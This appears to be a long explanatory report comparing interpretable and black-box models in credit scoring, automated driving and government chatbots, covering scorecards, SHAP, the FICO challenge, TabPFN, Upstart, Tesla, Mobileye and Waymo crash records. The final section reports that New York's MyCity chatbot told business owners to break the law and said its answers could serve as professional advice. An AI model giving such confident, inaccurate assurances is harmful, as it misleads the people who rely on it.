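A scorecard awards points for a few facts about an applicant, adds them up and compares the total with a pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 85, and the applicant has paid late once in two years, uses 78% of their credit card limit, opened their oldest account five years ago and has recently applied for credit twice. Real scorecards usually use more facts.

| Fact | Possible points | This applicant | Points lost | Average among narrow passes |
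|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments in two years | None 40, one 25, more 10 | 25 | 15 | 38 |
| Share of card limits in use | Under 30% 35, 30–69% 22, higher 8 | 8 | 27 | 18 |
| Age of oldest account | 10 years or more 25, 3–9 years 17, less 8 | 17 | 8 | 15 |
| Credit applications in six months | 0–1 20, 2–3 12, more 4 | 12 | 8 | 15 |
| Total | Maximum 120 | 62 | 58 | 86 |

The points usually come from logistic regression, a statistical method that fits weights to past loans. If 85 points mean odds of repayment of 10 to 1, and every 20 points double the odds, then:

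odds = 10 × 2^((score − 85) ÷ 20)

At 62 points the odds are about 4.5 to 1. That is an 18% chance of default, compared with 9% at the pass mark.

The applicant lost the most points for high card use, followed by the late payment, so these are the main reasons for the refusal. The applicant can also work out how to pass. Paying the cards down below 30% of their limits would add 27 points and bring the total to 89, which is a pass. Paying them down to 50% would bring it to only 76.

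Another common method compares the applicant with people who only just passed. By that standard, this applicant is 13 points short on late payments and 10 short on card use, so the late payment becomes the main reason. Even a transparent scorecard therefore doesn't give one correct ranking of reasons, but anyone with the scorecard can see how many points the applicant lost for each.

### Why a black box can give the wrong reasons

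A black-box model, which may combine hundreds of decision trees or pass the facts through a neural network, has no column of points to read, so the lender needs a second program to estimate how much each fact contributed to the prediction. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, SHAP, as popular in the industry. SHAP starts from a reference applicant, switches the facts one at a time to those of the real applicant, and averages each fact's effect on the prediction over every possible order of switching.

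Suppose a model predicts a 5% chance of default for everyone except people with both high card use and many recent applications, for whom it predicts 25%. A lender refuses an applicant with both. If SHAP compares the applicant with a reference applicant who has neither, it divides the extra 20 percentage points equally between the two factors, and the notice lists both as reasons. If the reference applicant also has high card use, SHAP assigns all 20 points to the recent applications, and the notice lists only those. Fixing either problem would lower the prediction to 5%, but the second notice omits card use.

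Other methods train a simple model to copy the black box and then read reasons from the copy. Rudin (2018) points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a copy that is right 90% of the time gives a wrong account of one case in ten. Even when the copy makes the same prediction as the black box, it may rely on different facts. For example, if a model predicts arrests from only age and criminal record, a copy that uses race could still match it fairly well, because race is correlated with both.

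Some complaints about such explanations apply to scorecards too. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018) object in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* that a lender might refuse one person for having too many accounts while approving another with just as many. A scorecard can do the same if the second person earned more points elsewhere, but it shows where those points came from.

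### Which rules still apply

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to state the specific principal reasons for a refusal or tell applicants that they can ask for them. A lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, and listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of credit history" can be enough. The law therefore doesn't require a model that the applicant could follow.

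In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces these rules for many lenders, applied them to black-box models. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, the bureau told lenders that they must give precise reasons even if their model is too complex for them to identify those reasons. A lender that couldn't do this would have had to use another model.

The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* lists several items about refusals by AI or complex models among the withdrawn guidance. But the circular only interpreted the law, and as of late 2026 the act and Regulation B still require specific reasons, with no exception for complex models. Lenders have lost the regulator's plainest statement of what this requirement means, and they may reasonably expect the bureau to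 check less often.

Applicants see the notice but not the model, so they probably won't notice a wrong reason that sounds plausible.

### A contest about explaining black boxes

In 2018 FICO, whose credit score most large US lenders use, held the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge. It supplied data on about 10,000 applications by homeowners for credit secured on their homes. For each application, the data included 23 facts from credit records and whether the borrower fell at least 90 days behind on payments within two years, as about half did.

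Rudin and the historian Joanna Radin wrote an essay about the contest in 2019. The Inclusive Design Research Centre's summary, *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*, describes the contest's goal as building a complicated black box and then explaining it. Rudin's team at Duke University instead submitted a model that needed no separate explanation.

The Duke model works like several scorecards joined together. It sorts the 23 facts into ten groups, such as missed payments and the age of accounts. It scores each group with its own points, converts those points into a probability of default, and takes a weighted sum of the ten probabilities to make the final prediction. The team also required the predicted risk to move in a sensible direction, so a longer credit history, for instance, could not raise it.

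The Duke model gained transparency with almost no loss of accuracy. Rudin and Radin reported that the interpretable and black-box models differed by less than 1% in accuracy, which was within the margin of error. The team's fuller paper, *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), uses AUC to measure how well each model ranked borrowers. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen repayer, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The Duke model scored about 0.80, slightly above the boosted trees and neural networks.

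The black boxes also did better when the team gave them the facts in the same form its own model used, divided into ranges such as "48 months or less". Much of the accuracy came from preparing the data well, which any lender can do. The contest also favoured simple models, because FICO had already reduced each credit record to 23 meaningful facts.

The Duke model's reasons weren't always useful. For one applicant with a 95.2% predicted risk, Chen and colleagues list four main factors. Two are that the average age of the applicant's accounts was 48 months or less, and that it was 69 months or less. The first implies the second, so the applicant gets only three distinct reasons. Another important input is an "external risk estimate", apparently a score from elsewhere. Even someone who follows all of the model's arithmetic can't trace that number back to the borrower's record.

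FICO named winners from IBM, Duke and New York University. It judged the explanations by how useful they were to a data scientist who could not see the model's prediction, and by how long they took to work through. IBM's researchers, like Duke's, avoided a black box. IBM's readable rules gave only a yes or a no and, according to the Duke paper, had an AUC of about 0.62. The contest rewarded clear explanations even when the model behind them ranked borrowers less well.

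### Can a company sell a simple model?

Rudin argues that companies prefer black-box models partly because they can charge for them. Her main example is COMPAS, a secret formula that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. She found that three short rules about age, sex and past offences were about as accurate as COMPAS on records from Broward County, Florida. The rules are free, and she sees no clear way for a company to profit from them.

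COMPAS also needs more than 130 entries per person. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms contain at least one error, compared with 3% for a rule that needs three entries. Such errors harm the defendant but not the vendor, so the vendor has little reason to simplify the form.

Chen and colleagues raised the same issue with FICO. They wondered whether the company would prefer a "secret sauce", and wrote that they might have served the needs of FICO's customers better than those of FICO itself.

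FICO's own business complicates Rudin's argument. Its traditional score groups credit records into five categories and adds up points, much like the scorecard above. The company has sold the score for decades, publishing the approximate weight of each category but keeping the formula secret. Rudin notes that COMPAS would also be interpretable if its owner published it. A company can therefore profit from a simple model by hiding it, so her argument explains why companies keep models secret better than it explains why they make them complex.

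A vendor gains more from complexity when its customers could build the simple version themselves. Banks have statisticians who can make a good scorecard, so a start-up that wants to sell a model to banks has to offer something they don't have.

Rudin proposes banning black-box models from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would make companies report how accurate the best interpretable model was. Either rule would reveal whether customers were paying for better predictions, but only if someone built the interpretable model carefully.

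### Simple models against the newest ones

Rudin called it a myth that accuracy requires opacity, at least for tables of meaningful facts. Early comparisons mostly supported this view. In 2003 a team led by Bart Baesens compared 17 methods on eight credit datasets and found that logistic regression did nearly as well as the best. In 2015 Stefan Lessmann and colleagues tested 41 methods and found that some combinations of many models, including random forests, clearly beat logistic regression. By 2021 boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, were the usual choice for maximum accuracy, and deep neural networks had not improved on them.

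TabPFN, published in *Nature* in January 2025, is a neural network trained on millions of artificial tables to make predictions from new ones. A lender gives it past loans with their outcomes and a new application, and it returns the probability of default in one step, without further training. It beat boosted trees on general benchmarks of tables with up to 10,000 rows.

Baesens and colleagues tested TabPFN's successors on 14 loan datasets in 2026. The 2025 version ranked in the middle. But TabPFN-3, released in May 2026, ranked first of 33 methods with an average AUC of 0.764, ahead of a tuned version of CatBoost, a boosted-tree program, at 0.750. TabPFN-3 also beat logistic regression on all 14 datasets.

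They then changed the amount of data and the share of borrowers who defaulted, using each method's default settings.

| Test | TabPFN-3 | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 loans | 0.700 | 0.677 | 0.673 |
| Large datasets, 15% default | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.716 |
| The same datasets, 0.25% default | 0.718 | 0.683 | 0.689 |

In the second row, TabPFN-3 would correctly rank about seven more pairs than logistic regression if each model ranked 100 random pairs of a defaulter and a repayer by risk. That difference could be worth a lot of money over thousands of loans. When defaults were very rare, the gap shrank to about three pairs, and logistic regression slightly outperformed CatBoost.

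A carefully built scorecard might close part of the gap. The benchmark included plain logistic regression but no model like Duke's, which divides each fact into ranges before assigning points. Baesens and colleagues themselves cite studies in which interpretable methods were only slightly less accurate.

TabPFN-3 also predicted too few defaults on all 14 datasets, by 1.42 percentage points on average. At that rate, a lender with 10,000 loans would see about 142 more defaults than the model predicted. Logistic regression was off by 0.08 points on average. A lender can correct this bias if it has enough recent data, and the bias matters less when the lender only needs to rank applicants.

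The newest version, from September 2026, is stronger still. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by the model's developer, Prior Labs, ranks the model first among 89 methods on TabArena, a general benchmark for tables. The model won 96% of its comparisons there with the best method that wasn't pre-trained in this way. On a harder benchmark, tuned neural networks of an older kind still did best on very large tables and on tests that use past data to predict later outcomes. TabPFN-3.5 matched the best of these networks on those prediction tests when the largest tables were excluded.

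Lenders always have to predict later outcomes, but Baesens and colleagues divided their loans at random, so a model could learn from loans made in the same period as those it had to predict. Predicting outcomes after the economy changes is harder.

Simple models no longer match the best black boxes on tabular data in general, and the gap has widened since 2025. For loans, the gap is small but consistent. A lender that chooses TabPFN-3 over plain logistic regression can now justify the choice by accuracy alone, which was much harder in 2018. But the lender will find it harder to establish why an applicant was refused, because each prediction depends on the past loans in the table and on what the model learned from artificial data.

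### Upstart's 1,600 variables

Upstart runs an online marketplace where banks use its model to approve and price personal loans. Before going public in December 2020, Upstart reported in its prospectus that the model used more than 1,600 variables and had been trained on over nine million repayment events. It also cited an internal study in which the model could have cut large banks' losses by almost 75% without reducing the number of people approved.

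Investors can learn little about a model's accuracy from its number of variables, since the models in FICO's contest used 23. The number isn't a good signal in Spence's sense either, because a poor modeller can add variables as easily as a good one. But a bank can infer from it that building the same thing would be a struggle.

Some evidence also suggested that the model was useful. In 2019 the CFPB published results from a comparison that Upstart had run under an agreement with the bureau. The model approved 27% more applicants than a conventional one, at average interest rates 16% lower. It also used information that the conventional model lacked, such as education and employment, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the extra information and how much from the model's complexity.

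The shares sold for $20 at the listing and reached almost $400 in October 2021, as annual revenue more than tripled to $849 million. Most of that revenue came from fees, while banks and outside investors held most of the loans and bore most of the losses.

US interest rates began to rise in March 2022. The investors who bought Upstart's loans wanted higher returns, and more borrowers were missing payments as pandemic support ran out. Interest on the loans could not go above about 36%, so the model rejected applicants it would have approved a year earlier. In May Upstart cut its revenue forecast and reported holding about $600 million of loans itself. Its shares fell 56% in a day and ended the year at about $13.

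Upstart's investor presentations show that loans made in 2021 returned less than their target. Upstart had warned in its prospectus that the model was largely untested in a downturn. A simple scorecard built on data from the same years would probably also have been too optimistic, because government payments had kept defaults unusually low. The shortfall is therefore poor evidence that a simple model would have done better, but it shows that 1,600 variables could not make up for the lack of a downturn in the data.

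Upstart discloses more about its errors than most companies that sell AI. Besides returns, it has published default rates by its own risk grades and by credit score, and its grades separate good loans from bad ones much better than credit scores do. But these figures cover only loans that Upstart's model approved. Applicants with low credit scores got loans only if the model rated them well on other factors, which makes the score look less informative than it would be among all applicants.

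Upstart's formula remains secret, although the law firm Relman Colfax tested the model for discrimination between 2020 and 2024 with the company's cooperation. The CFPB had also been reviewing changes to the model under its agreement with Upstart, but it ended the agreement in June 2022 at Upstart's request. Upstart wanted to add many new variables quickly as the economy changed, and the bureau had said it needed time to review them. This is unusually direct evidence of business pressure reducing outside checks, though the pressure came from a troubled lending market, not a wish to impress investors.

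### What explanations cost, and who pays for them

Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, measured how much profit a firm loses by using a targeting rule it can state in one sentence. The study concerns marketing, not credit. In an experiment with 176,961 households, a retailer had mailed a $10 discount to a randomly chosen group, so Zhang could estimate the profit from different ways of choosing who should get it.

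The best sentence had three conditions about when customers had spent money. It earned 23 cents (7.5%) less per customer than the best black box, but 38 cents more than mailing everyone. It therefore captured about 62% of the black box's gain over mailing everyone (38 of 61 cents). The best sentence written directly from the data also earned more than one made by simplifying the black box.

For a retailer with 10 million customers, 23 cents each comes to $2.3 million per campaign month. Zhang compares this with a fine of about $20 million under European privacy law. If the retailer has a 10% chance of being caught, the expected fine is $2 million, so it might prefer to break the law. A lender should lose less than this retailer by choosing a checkable model, because a scorecard can use dozens of facts and doesn't have to fit in a sentence.

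Requiring explanations can also affect competition. *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022) models two competing firms whose customers differ in how much they value explanations. If the law lets the firms choose how much to explain, they can offer different products and avoid a price war. Forcing both to explain everything removes that difference and can leave firms and customers worse off. The paper finds that requiring some explanation often helps society, but that an unregulated market can sometimes do just as well.

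This result holds even though the model assumes that explanations cost nothing to produce. But the model also assumes that customers can see each product's quality before they buy, which leaves out the problem that makes opaque designs worrying. It also relies on firms earning more when they give customers explanations they like. A refused applicant doesn't become a customer, so a lender earns nothing by explaining the refusal well, and competition alone gives it little reason to do so.

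## Automated driving with one learned system or separately tested parts

Car crashes leave wreckage and often a police report, so they are easier to detect than a lender's mistakes, which rejected applicants may never discover. But injury crashes are rare. Human drivers have about four per million miles in the cities where Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has measured its record. A new firm may therefore drive for months before anyone can tell whether its software is safer than a person, and investors have to value the firm in the meantime.

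### Two ways to pass a cyclist

Suppose a car approaches a cyclist who is about to swerve around a parked van. In a modular design, a perception program turns the sensor readings into a list of objects, such as a cyclist 30 metres ahead and a van at the kerb. A prediction program estimates where each object will go, perhaps giving a 70% chance that the cyclist moves left. A planning program compares possible paths and picks one. Engineers can test each part alone, for instance by giving the planner an invented scene and measuring how much room it leaves the cyclist. They can also set limits that every plan must obey, such as a minimum gap.

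In an end-to-end design, one neural network takes in camera images and produces the steering and pedal commands. It learns largely by imitating recordings of human drivers. Engineers at the chipmaker Nvidia showed in 2016 that a small network could learn to follow roads from about 72 hours of such recordings, without labeled examples of lane markings. An end-to-end design has no list of detected objects or separate planner to test, so engineers have to judge the whole system by how it drives.

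Many systems fall between these designs. Modular cars have long used neural networks for perception, and their planners can be learned too. UniAD, a research system from 2023, keeps separate modules for tracking, prediction and planning but trains them together. The choice of design matters less to someone checking a system than whether its parts exchange information a person can read and whether a written limit can overrule the result.

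### What an investigator can learn after a crash

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found from the car's records that its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software repeatedly switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for people walking across the road away from a pedestrian crossing. When the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, a rule meant to prevent false alarms delayed braking for one second.

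The board gave the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause, but it could also name several software faults, each of which engineers could correct. The modular design made the faults easy to find afterwards but did not prevent them. The brittle rules described earlier similarly fail in cases that nobody foresaw.

After a similar crash with an end-to-end car, an investigator would have the video and the commands the network gave. The investigator could replay the scene with the bicycle removed or the street better lit, and see whether the car braked. That might reveal what caused the error, but there would be no faulty line of code to rewrite. The developer would have to add training examples and retrain the network, which can change the car's behaviour in other situations.

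Some end-to-end networks also produce a readable by-product, such as a map of the objects around the car. If a pedestrian is missing from that map, the network probably failed to detect her. But the investigator can't be sure, even if the map shows her, that the network used that information to steer.

The public may learn little about a crash whether the car uses one learned system or separately tested parts. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found the three crashes in federal records, but heavy redactions limit what outsiders can learn from them. That secrecy comes from how companies and regulators handle the records, so a modular car's records could be just as hard to obtain.

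### Tesla removes its driving code

Tesla sells driver-assistance software called Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers and brakes while the driver supervises. Until version 12, neural networks interpreted the camera images, and code written by engineers made many of the driving decisions. Regulators could object to a particular decision. In 2022, for example, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars because a setting let them roll slowly through stop signs, and fixed the problem by disabling the setting.

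Version 12 of Tesla's driving software reached customers in early 2024. According to Tesla's release notes, a single network trained on millions of video clips replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for driving on city streets. The network had to learn from examples to stop completely at stop signs, but most human drivers roll through them. Musk said Tesla had to search its recordings for drivers who stopped completely. When he demonstrated the software in a live broadcast in August 2023, he had to brake because the car was starting to drive through a red light.

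Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk gives the best account of Tesla's decision. The engineer Dhaval Shroff pitched the idea as ChatGPT for cars in December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release. The following April, Musk rode in a test car for 25 minutes, mostly without intervening, and was impressed. Tesla's engineers were also tracking how far a car could go before a person took over. Both facts support the view that Tesla chose the design because it was useful, but the comparison with ChatGPT suggests that fashion helped to sell the idea inside the company.

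Musk has been unusually direct with investors about how much Tesla's value depends on autonomy. In 2022 he called it the difference between Tesla being "worth a lot of money and being worth basically zero". In April 2024 he told analysts that anyone who doubted Tesla would solve autonomy "should not be an investor in the company". On the third-quarter 2025 earnings call, according to AlphaStreet's transcript, he said there were millions of Teslas on the road that "with a software update become full self-driving cars".

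The promise about existing cars restricts Tesla's design, even though none of these statements encourages investors to prefer a neural network to written code. Those cars have cameras but no lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), and their owners drive almost anywhere. Tesla therefore needs software that can handle unfamiliar streets using cameras alone, and learning from millions of clips looks most attractive for that task. Investors' expectations may have indirectly pushed Tesla towards an opaque design, even if investors never thought about architecture.

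Tesla has repeatedly missed its dates for driverless cars. In 2019 Musk predicted that more than a million robotaxis (driverless taxis) would be on the road in 2020. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that in October 2026 Tesla promised unsupervised driving in customers' cars the following year. Tesla's investor documents are more cautious than Musk's predictions. A footnote in its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says that FSD (Supervised) needs active supervision and "does not make the vehicle autonomous".

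Investors in Tesla are still paying for the expected success of future products, which include its humanoid robot as well as its driving software. *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results* (Lambert, 2026) reports that revenue was flat in the third quarter of 2026 and operating income fell 56% as spending on AI and robots rose. *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026) gives a share price of $386.47 and earnings of $0.22 a share for the quarter, which puts the price at about 440 times annualized earnings.

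*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) cites Tesla as evidence that economic and competitive pressure overrides concern for explainability. It gives the example one sentence and doesn't examine whether the new software drove better than the old.

### Mobileye's case for written limits

Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driver-assistance chips and software to carmakers, has published the most detailed argument against relying on one learned system. In 2017 its founder, Amnon Shashua, and his colleagues Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shaked Shammah pointed out that human driving causes about one death per million hours. To show by counting crashes that a car is a thousand times safer, a company would need on the order of a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles, and any change to the software could mean starting again.

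Their alternative was a set of formal rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. One rule sets the gap a car must leave so that it can stop in time even if the car in front brakes as hard as possible:

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² ÷ 2*b* − *u*² ÷ 2*B*

Here *v* is the car's speed, *u* is the speed of the car in front, and *ρ* is the reaction time. The rule assumes the worst case, in which the car accelerates at *a* until it reacts and then brakes at only *b*, while the car in front brakes at *B*. If both travel at 20 metres per second (45 mph), with a reaction time of half a second, *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8, the gap must be about 40 metres. If *b* is 6, a gap of 22 metres is enough. The arithmetic is easy to check, but someone still has to choose the braking figures, and a car that always leaves 40 metres will annoy its passengers because other drivers will keep cutting in.

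The rule also assumes that the car knows where the other vehicles are. To reduce perception errors, Mobileye developed one system that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar. If each misses something dangerous once in 10,000 hours, and the misses are unrelated, both will miss it about once in 100 million hours. But if even 1% of the misses have a shared cause, such as heavy snow, a joint miss happens about once in a million hours. The benefit depends almost entirely on how independent the two systems' misses are, which is hard to establish for rare events.

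In a 2024 essay, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz of Mobileye added that a network trained to imitate people can't distinguish common mistakes from rare but correct behaviour. Tesla's trouble with stop signs is an example. However, Mobileye sells the design it recommends and has no public record of driverless miles comparable to Waymo's.

### Situations that nobody wrote a rule for

The best argument for end-to-end learning is that drivers meet more situations than engineers can list. In October 2025, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, gave the example of a car that meets a large puddle and can either drive through it or briefly enter the empty oncoming lane. Most drivers would go around if they could see far enough ahead. A programmer would have to put a number on the discomfort of the puddle and another on the risk of the other lane, and do the same for fallen branches, loose dogs and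 double-parked vans. A network can learn these trade-offs from millions of human choices.

Elluswamy also argued that a modular car loses information between its parts. His example was birds on the road, where chickens may be crossing while geese are just standing there. A perception module that outputs "animal, 15 metres" omits whether the bird is crossing, which the planner needs. Engineers can add another label, but they have to foresee that it will matter.

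Training data contains few examples of rare events. In 2018, the Waymo researchers Mayank Bansal, Alex Krizhevsky and Abhijit Ogale trained a network on 30 million examples of human driving and found that imitation alone was not enough. The car did better once they added artificial mishaps, such as drifting out of the lane, to the training data and penalised collisions during training.

More information can even make a network worse at learning to drive from recordings of human drivers. In 2019 Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine described a network whose input includes the brake light on the dashboard. The light is on whenever the recorded driver is braking, so the network can learn to respond to the light instead of to pedestrians. It will then match the recordings very well but fail on the road.

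Waymo has drawn on both approaches. In 2024 its researchers presented EMMA, an experimental end-to-end model built on Google's Gemini, but reported that it could process only a few video frames and did not use lidar or radar. Waymo's taxis, as the company described them in December 2025, use large neural networks to perceive the scene, predict movements and propose paths. The networks exchange compressed signals that people cannot read, along with readable information about objects and roads. A separate layer on the car then checks each proposed path, but most of the system's driving ability is learned.

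Waymo objects more to Tesla's route to autonomy than to neural networks. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo has called the idea of developing a driver-assistance system into a driverless one a "false summit". A driver who has to take over once a month will find the software almost perfect, but a city full of driverless cars that need rescuing once a month would be unworkable.

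### Which design has capital favoured?

Wayve, a London company founded in 2017, sells end-to-end driving software to carmakers. It raised $1.05 billion in May 2024 in a round led by SoftBank and another $1.2 billion in February 2026.

| Company | Design | Valuation | Business at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wayve | One learned system | $8.6 billion, February 2026 | Contracts with carmakers, little revenue |
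| Mobileye | Separate components, written limits | About $17 billion at its 2022 listing, under $10 billion at the end of 2025 | About $1.9 billion of revenue in 2025 |
| Waymo | Learned models with a separate check | $126 billion, February 2026 | Paid driverless taxis |
| Tesla | One learned system | About $1.25 trillion, October 2026 | Mostly car sales |

By early 2026, investors valued Wayve about as highly as Mobileye, although Mobileye had far more revenue. This may not reflect a preference for the learned design. Mobileye faced strong competitors in China, and its customers cut their orders in 2024 after stockpiling chips, so its shares would probably have fallen regardless of its engineers' views on formal rules. Private valuations like Wayve's also tend to be high, because new investors often get protections that ordinary shareholders lack.

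Waymo's valuation is harder to explain by a preference for unchecked designs. Its investors valued it at almost fifteen times as much as Wayve, even though it keeps a separate check on its networks and publishes its crash record. They were probably paying for a working taxi service. Investors have favoured large learned models over hand-written driving code, but there is little sign that they have favoured designs without checks.

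### What the crash records count

According to Waymo, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026 in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. The cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, which is 82% fewer, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries. These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, or 0.7 per million miles, compared with 3.8 for human drivers. The analysis is Waymo's own, but the company publishes its data and methods, and the sample is large enough that chance can't explain the gap.

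Tesla's record is much shorter, since it began removing the safety monitors from its robotaxis only in January 2026. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, counts reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) up to September.

| | Waymo | Tesla robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | Over 270 million, to June 2026 | Nearly 2 million, to September 2026 |
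| Crashes | About 185 with injuries | 24 of any kind while driverless, 19 more with a monitor aboard |
| People involved | Remote staff advise the car | Remote staff sometimes drive; a safety driver in the San Francisco area |
| Sensors | Cameras, radar and lidar | Cameras |

The crash counts in the table measure different things. NHTSA's reports include very minor events. In older Waymo data, 45% of reported crashes changed the car's speed by less than 1 mph. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes one of Tesla's September reports, in which a car hit a pothole in Dallas at about 29 mph and a passenger afterward claimed to have sought medical care.

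Tesla's driverless cars had about 12 crashes per million miles, counting every report. Motorhead mentions more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and a smaller rival, Zoox, since 2021. Dividing all of them by Waymo's 270 million miles gives about 10 per million, which overstates Waymo's rate because some reports involve Zoox or a car with a test driver. Tesla's true rate may be much higher than Waymo's, but these totals can't establish that.

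Injuries are a better measure, but Tesla has driven too few miles for a reliable estimate. Motorhead describes one driverless injury crash in August or September. One crash in 2 million miles is consistent with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 2.8 per million miles, so Tesla's rate could be lower than Waymo's or several times higher.

Tesla's statements are hard to match to these records. In July 2026 its AI chief told investors that the cars had driven over 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). By Motorhead's count, Tesla had reported six driverless crashes for May and June alone, so whether the claim is true depends on what "notable" means.

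Tesla's first robotaxi safety report, in October, reported 3.1 million miles with no injuries, according to the machine-written summary in DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026). Tesla may have left out the Dallas passenger because nobody had confirmed the injury. The total includes miles in California, where Tesla's cars had a safety driver. In December Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari could not tell whether these included supervised miles (*Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). Companies have to report crashes, but not their miles or whether a human driver was present, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* by IIHS, an American insurers' research institute.

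Human involvement makes the crashes difficult to interpret. Motorhead found five in which a remote worker was driving the Tesla, usually because it had stopped and could not continue. Two of the crash reports mentioned the remote driver only in the written description. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) relays a count of eight crashes in the two months after the September launch of the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that four of them happened in driverless service at no more than about 5 mph, while the two with injuries happened in faster tests with a driver aboard.

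### Why the records cannot settle the design question

Even with perfect crash counts, we could not tell whether one learned system is safer than separately tested parts, because Waymo and Tesla differ in other ways. Waymo's cars use lidar, radar and detailed maps prepared in advance, while Tesla's rely on cameras and do without such maps. If a Tesla hits something in the dark that a Waymo would have avoided, the missing lidar may be the reason. The companies also serve different areas at different speeds, and Waymo has had years longer to fix its mistakes. Mileage does not measure safety either. According to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026), Musk declared victory in October after Tesla's robotaxis covered more miles than Waymo's in Austin for one week, although Waymo was driving seven times as many nationally.

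Tesla's change to version 12 came closer to a fair test. For a while, similar cars with the same cameras drove the same streets with either the old code or the new network. Tesla's investor update separates the miles driven with FSD version 12 onwards from earlier FSD miles, but it doesn't separate the crashes. If it did, outsiders could compare the versions after adjusting for the type of road and the age of the car. The result would still measure the software and supervising drivers together, and a smoother system may tempt drivers to pay less attention. But Tesla could easily publish the crash figures, and outsiders would learn more from them about what the neural network changed than from any comparison with Waymo.

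## Government chatbots in New York and Britain

In 2023, New York City and the British government each began building a chatbot to answer questions from their existing searchable pages. A government has no shares to sell, and its citizens can't easily switch to a rival. If investors and competitors push companies toward generative answers, public bodies should face much less pressure and should keep their searchable pages wherever those work better.

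### New York's advice to business owners

In October 2023 New York's mayor, Eric Adams, launched a chatbot for business owners. It was part of MyCity, a portal meant to bring the city's services together, and ran on Microsoft's Azure AI service. The city promised that the chatbot would answer from more than 2,000 city business web pages, which suggests that it used RAG, although the city published little about how it worked.

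In March 2024, the investigative news site The Markup published its tests of the chatbot in *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*. Reporters asked whether landlords had to accept tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy. City law forbids landlords to reject tenants over their source of income, with a minor exception for small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives. The chatbot once gave a reporter the right answer, but when ten of the site's staff asked the same question, it told all ten that landlords did not have to accept vouchers.

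The chatbot also wrote "Yes, you can make your restaurant cash-free", although a 2020 city law required businesses to accept cash. It told employers that they could take workers' tips and that no rules covered telling staff about schedule changes. It suggested that funeral homes could conceal their prices, which federal rules forbid. Rosalind Black of the legal aid group Legal Services NYC ran her own tests, and the chatbot told her that landlords could lock out a tenant and charge any rent they liked.

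The Markup picked the questions and did not report an error rate, so its tests don't show how often the chatbot was wrong overall. But all of these questions have settled answers that would fit on a web page. The city advised users to verify answers through the chatbot's links, but The Markup found that it often gave none. Without a link, an owner who wanted to check an answer had to search for the right page, which the chatbot was supposed to make unnecessary.

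### The city's defence

City officials knew the risk. Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, spoke on a panel that same month, a few weeks after a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's mistake. "That can't happen to government," Kim said, according to a recording obtained by the local news site THE CITY (2024). Rakesh Malhotra, whose company Nuvalence worked on the tool, told the panel that Kim's team always asked "How do we get to yes?" and did not treat concerns as a reason to slow down.

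After The Markup's report, Adams kept the chatbot online and promised to turn it into "the best chatbot system on the globe". Ingrid Lewis-Martin, the mayor's chief adviser, compared the chatbot to the early days of MapQuest, an online map service that had improved with time. The city added a warning not to use the answers as legal or professional advice. When The Markup asked the chatbot whether people could use it for professional business advice, it said yes.

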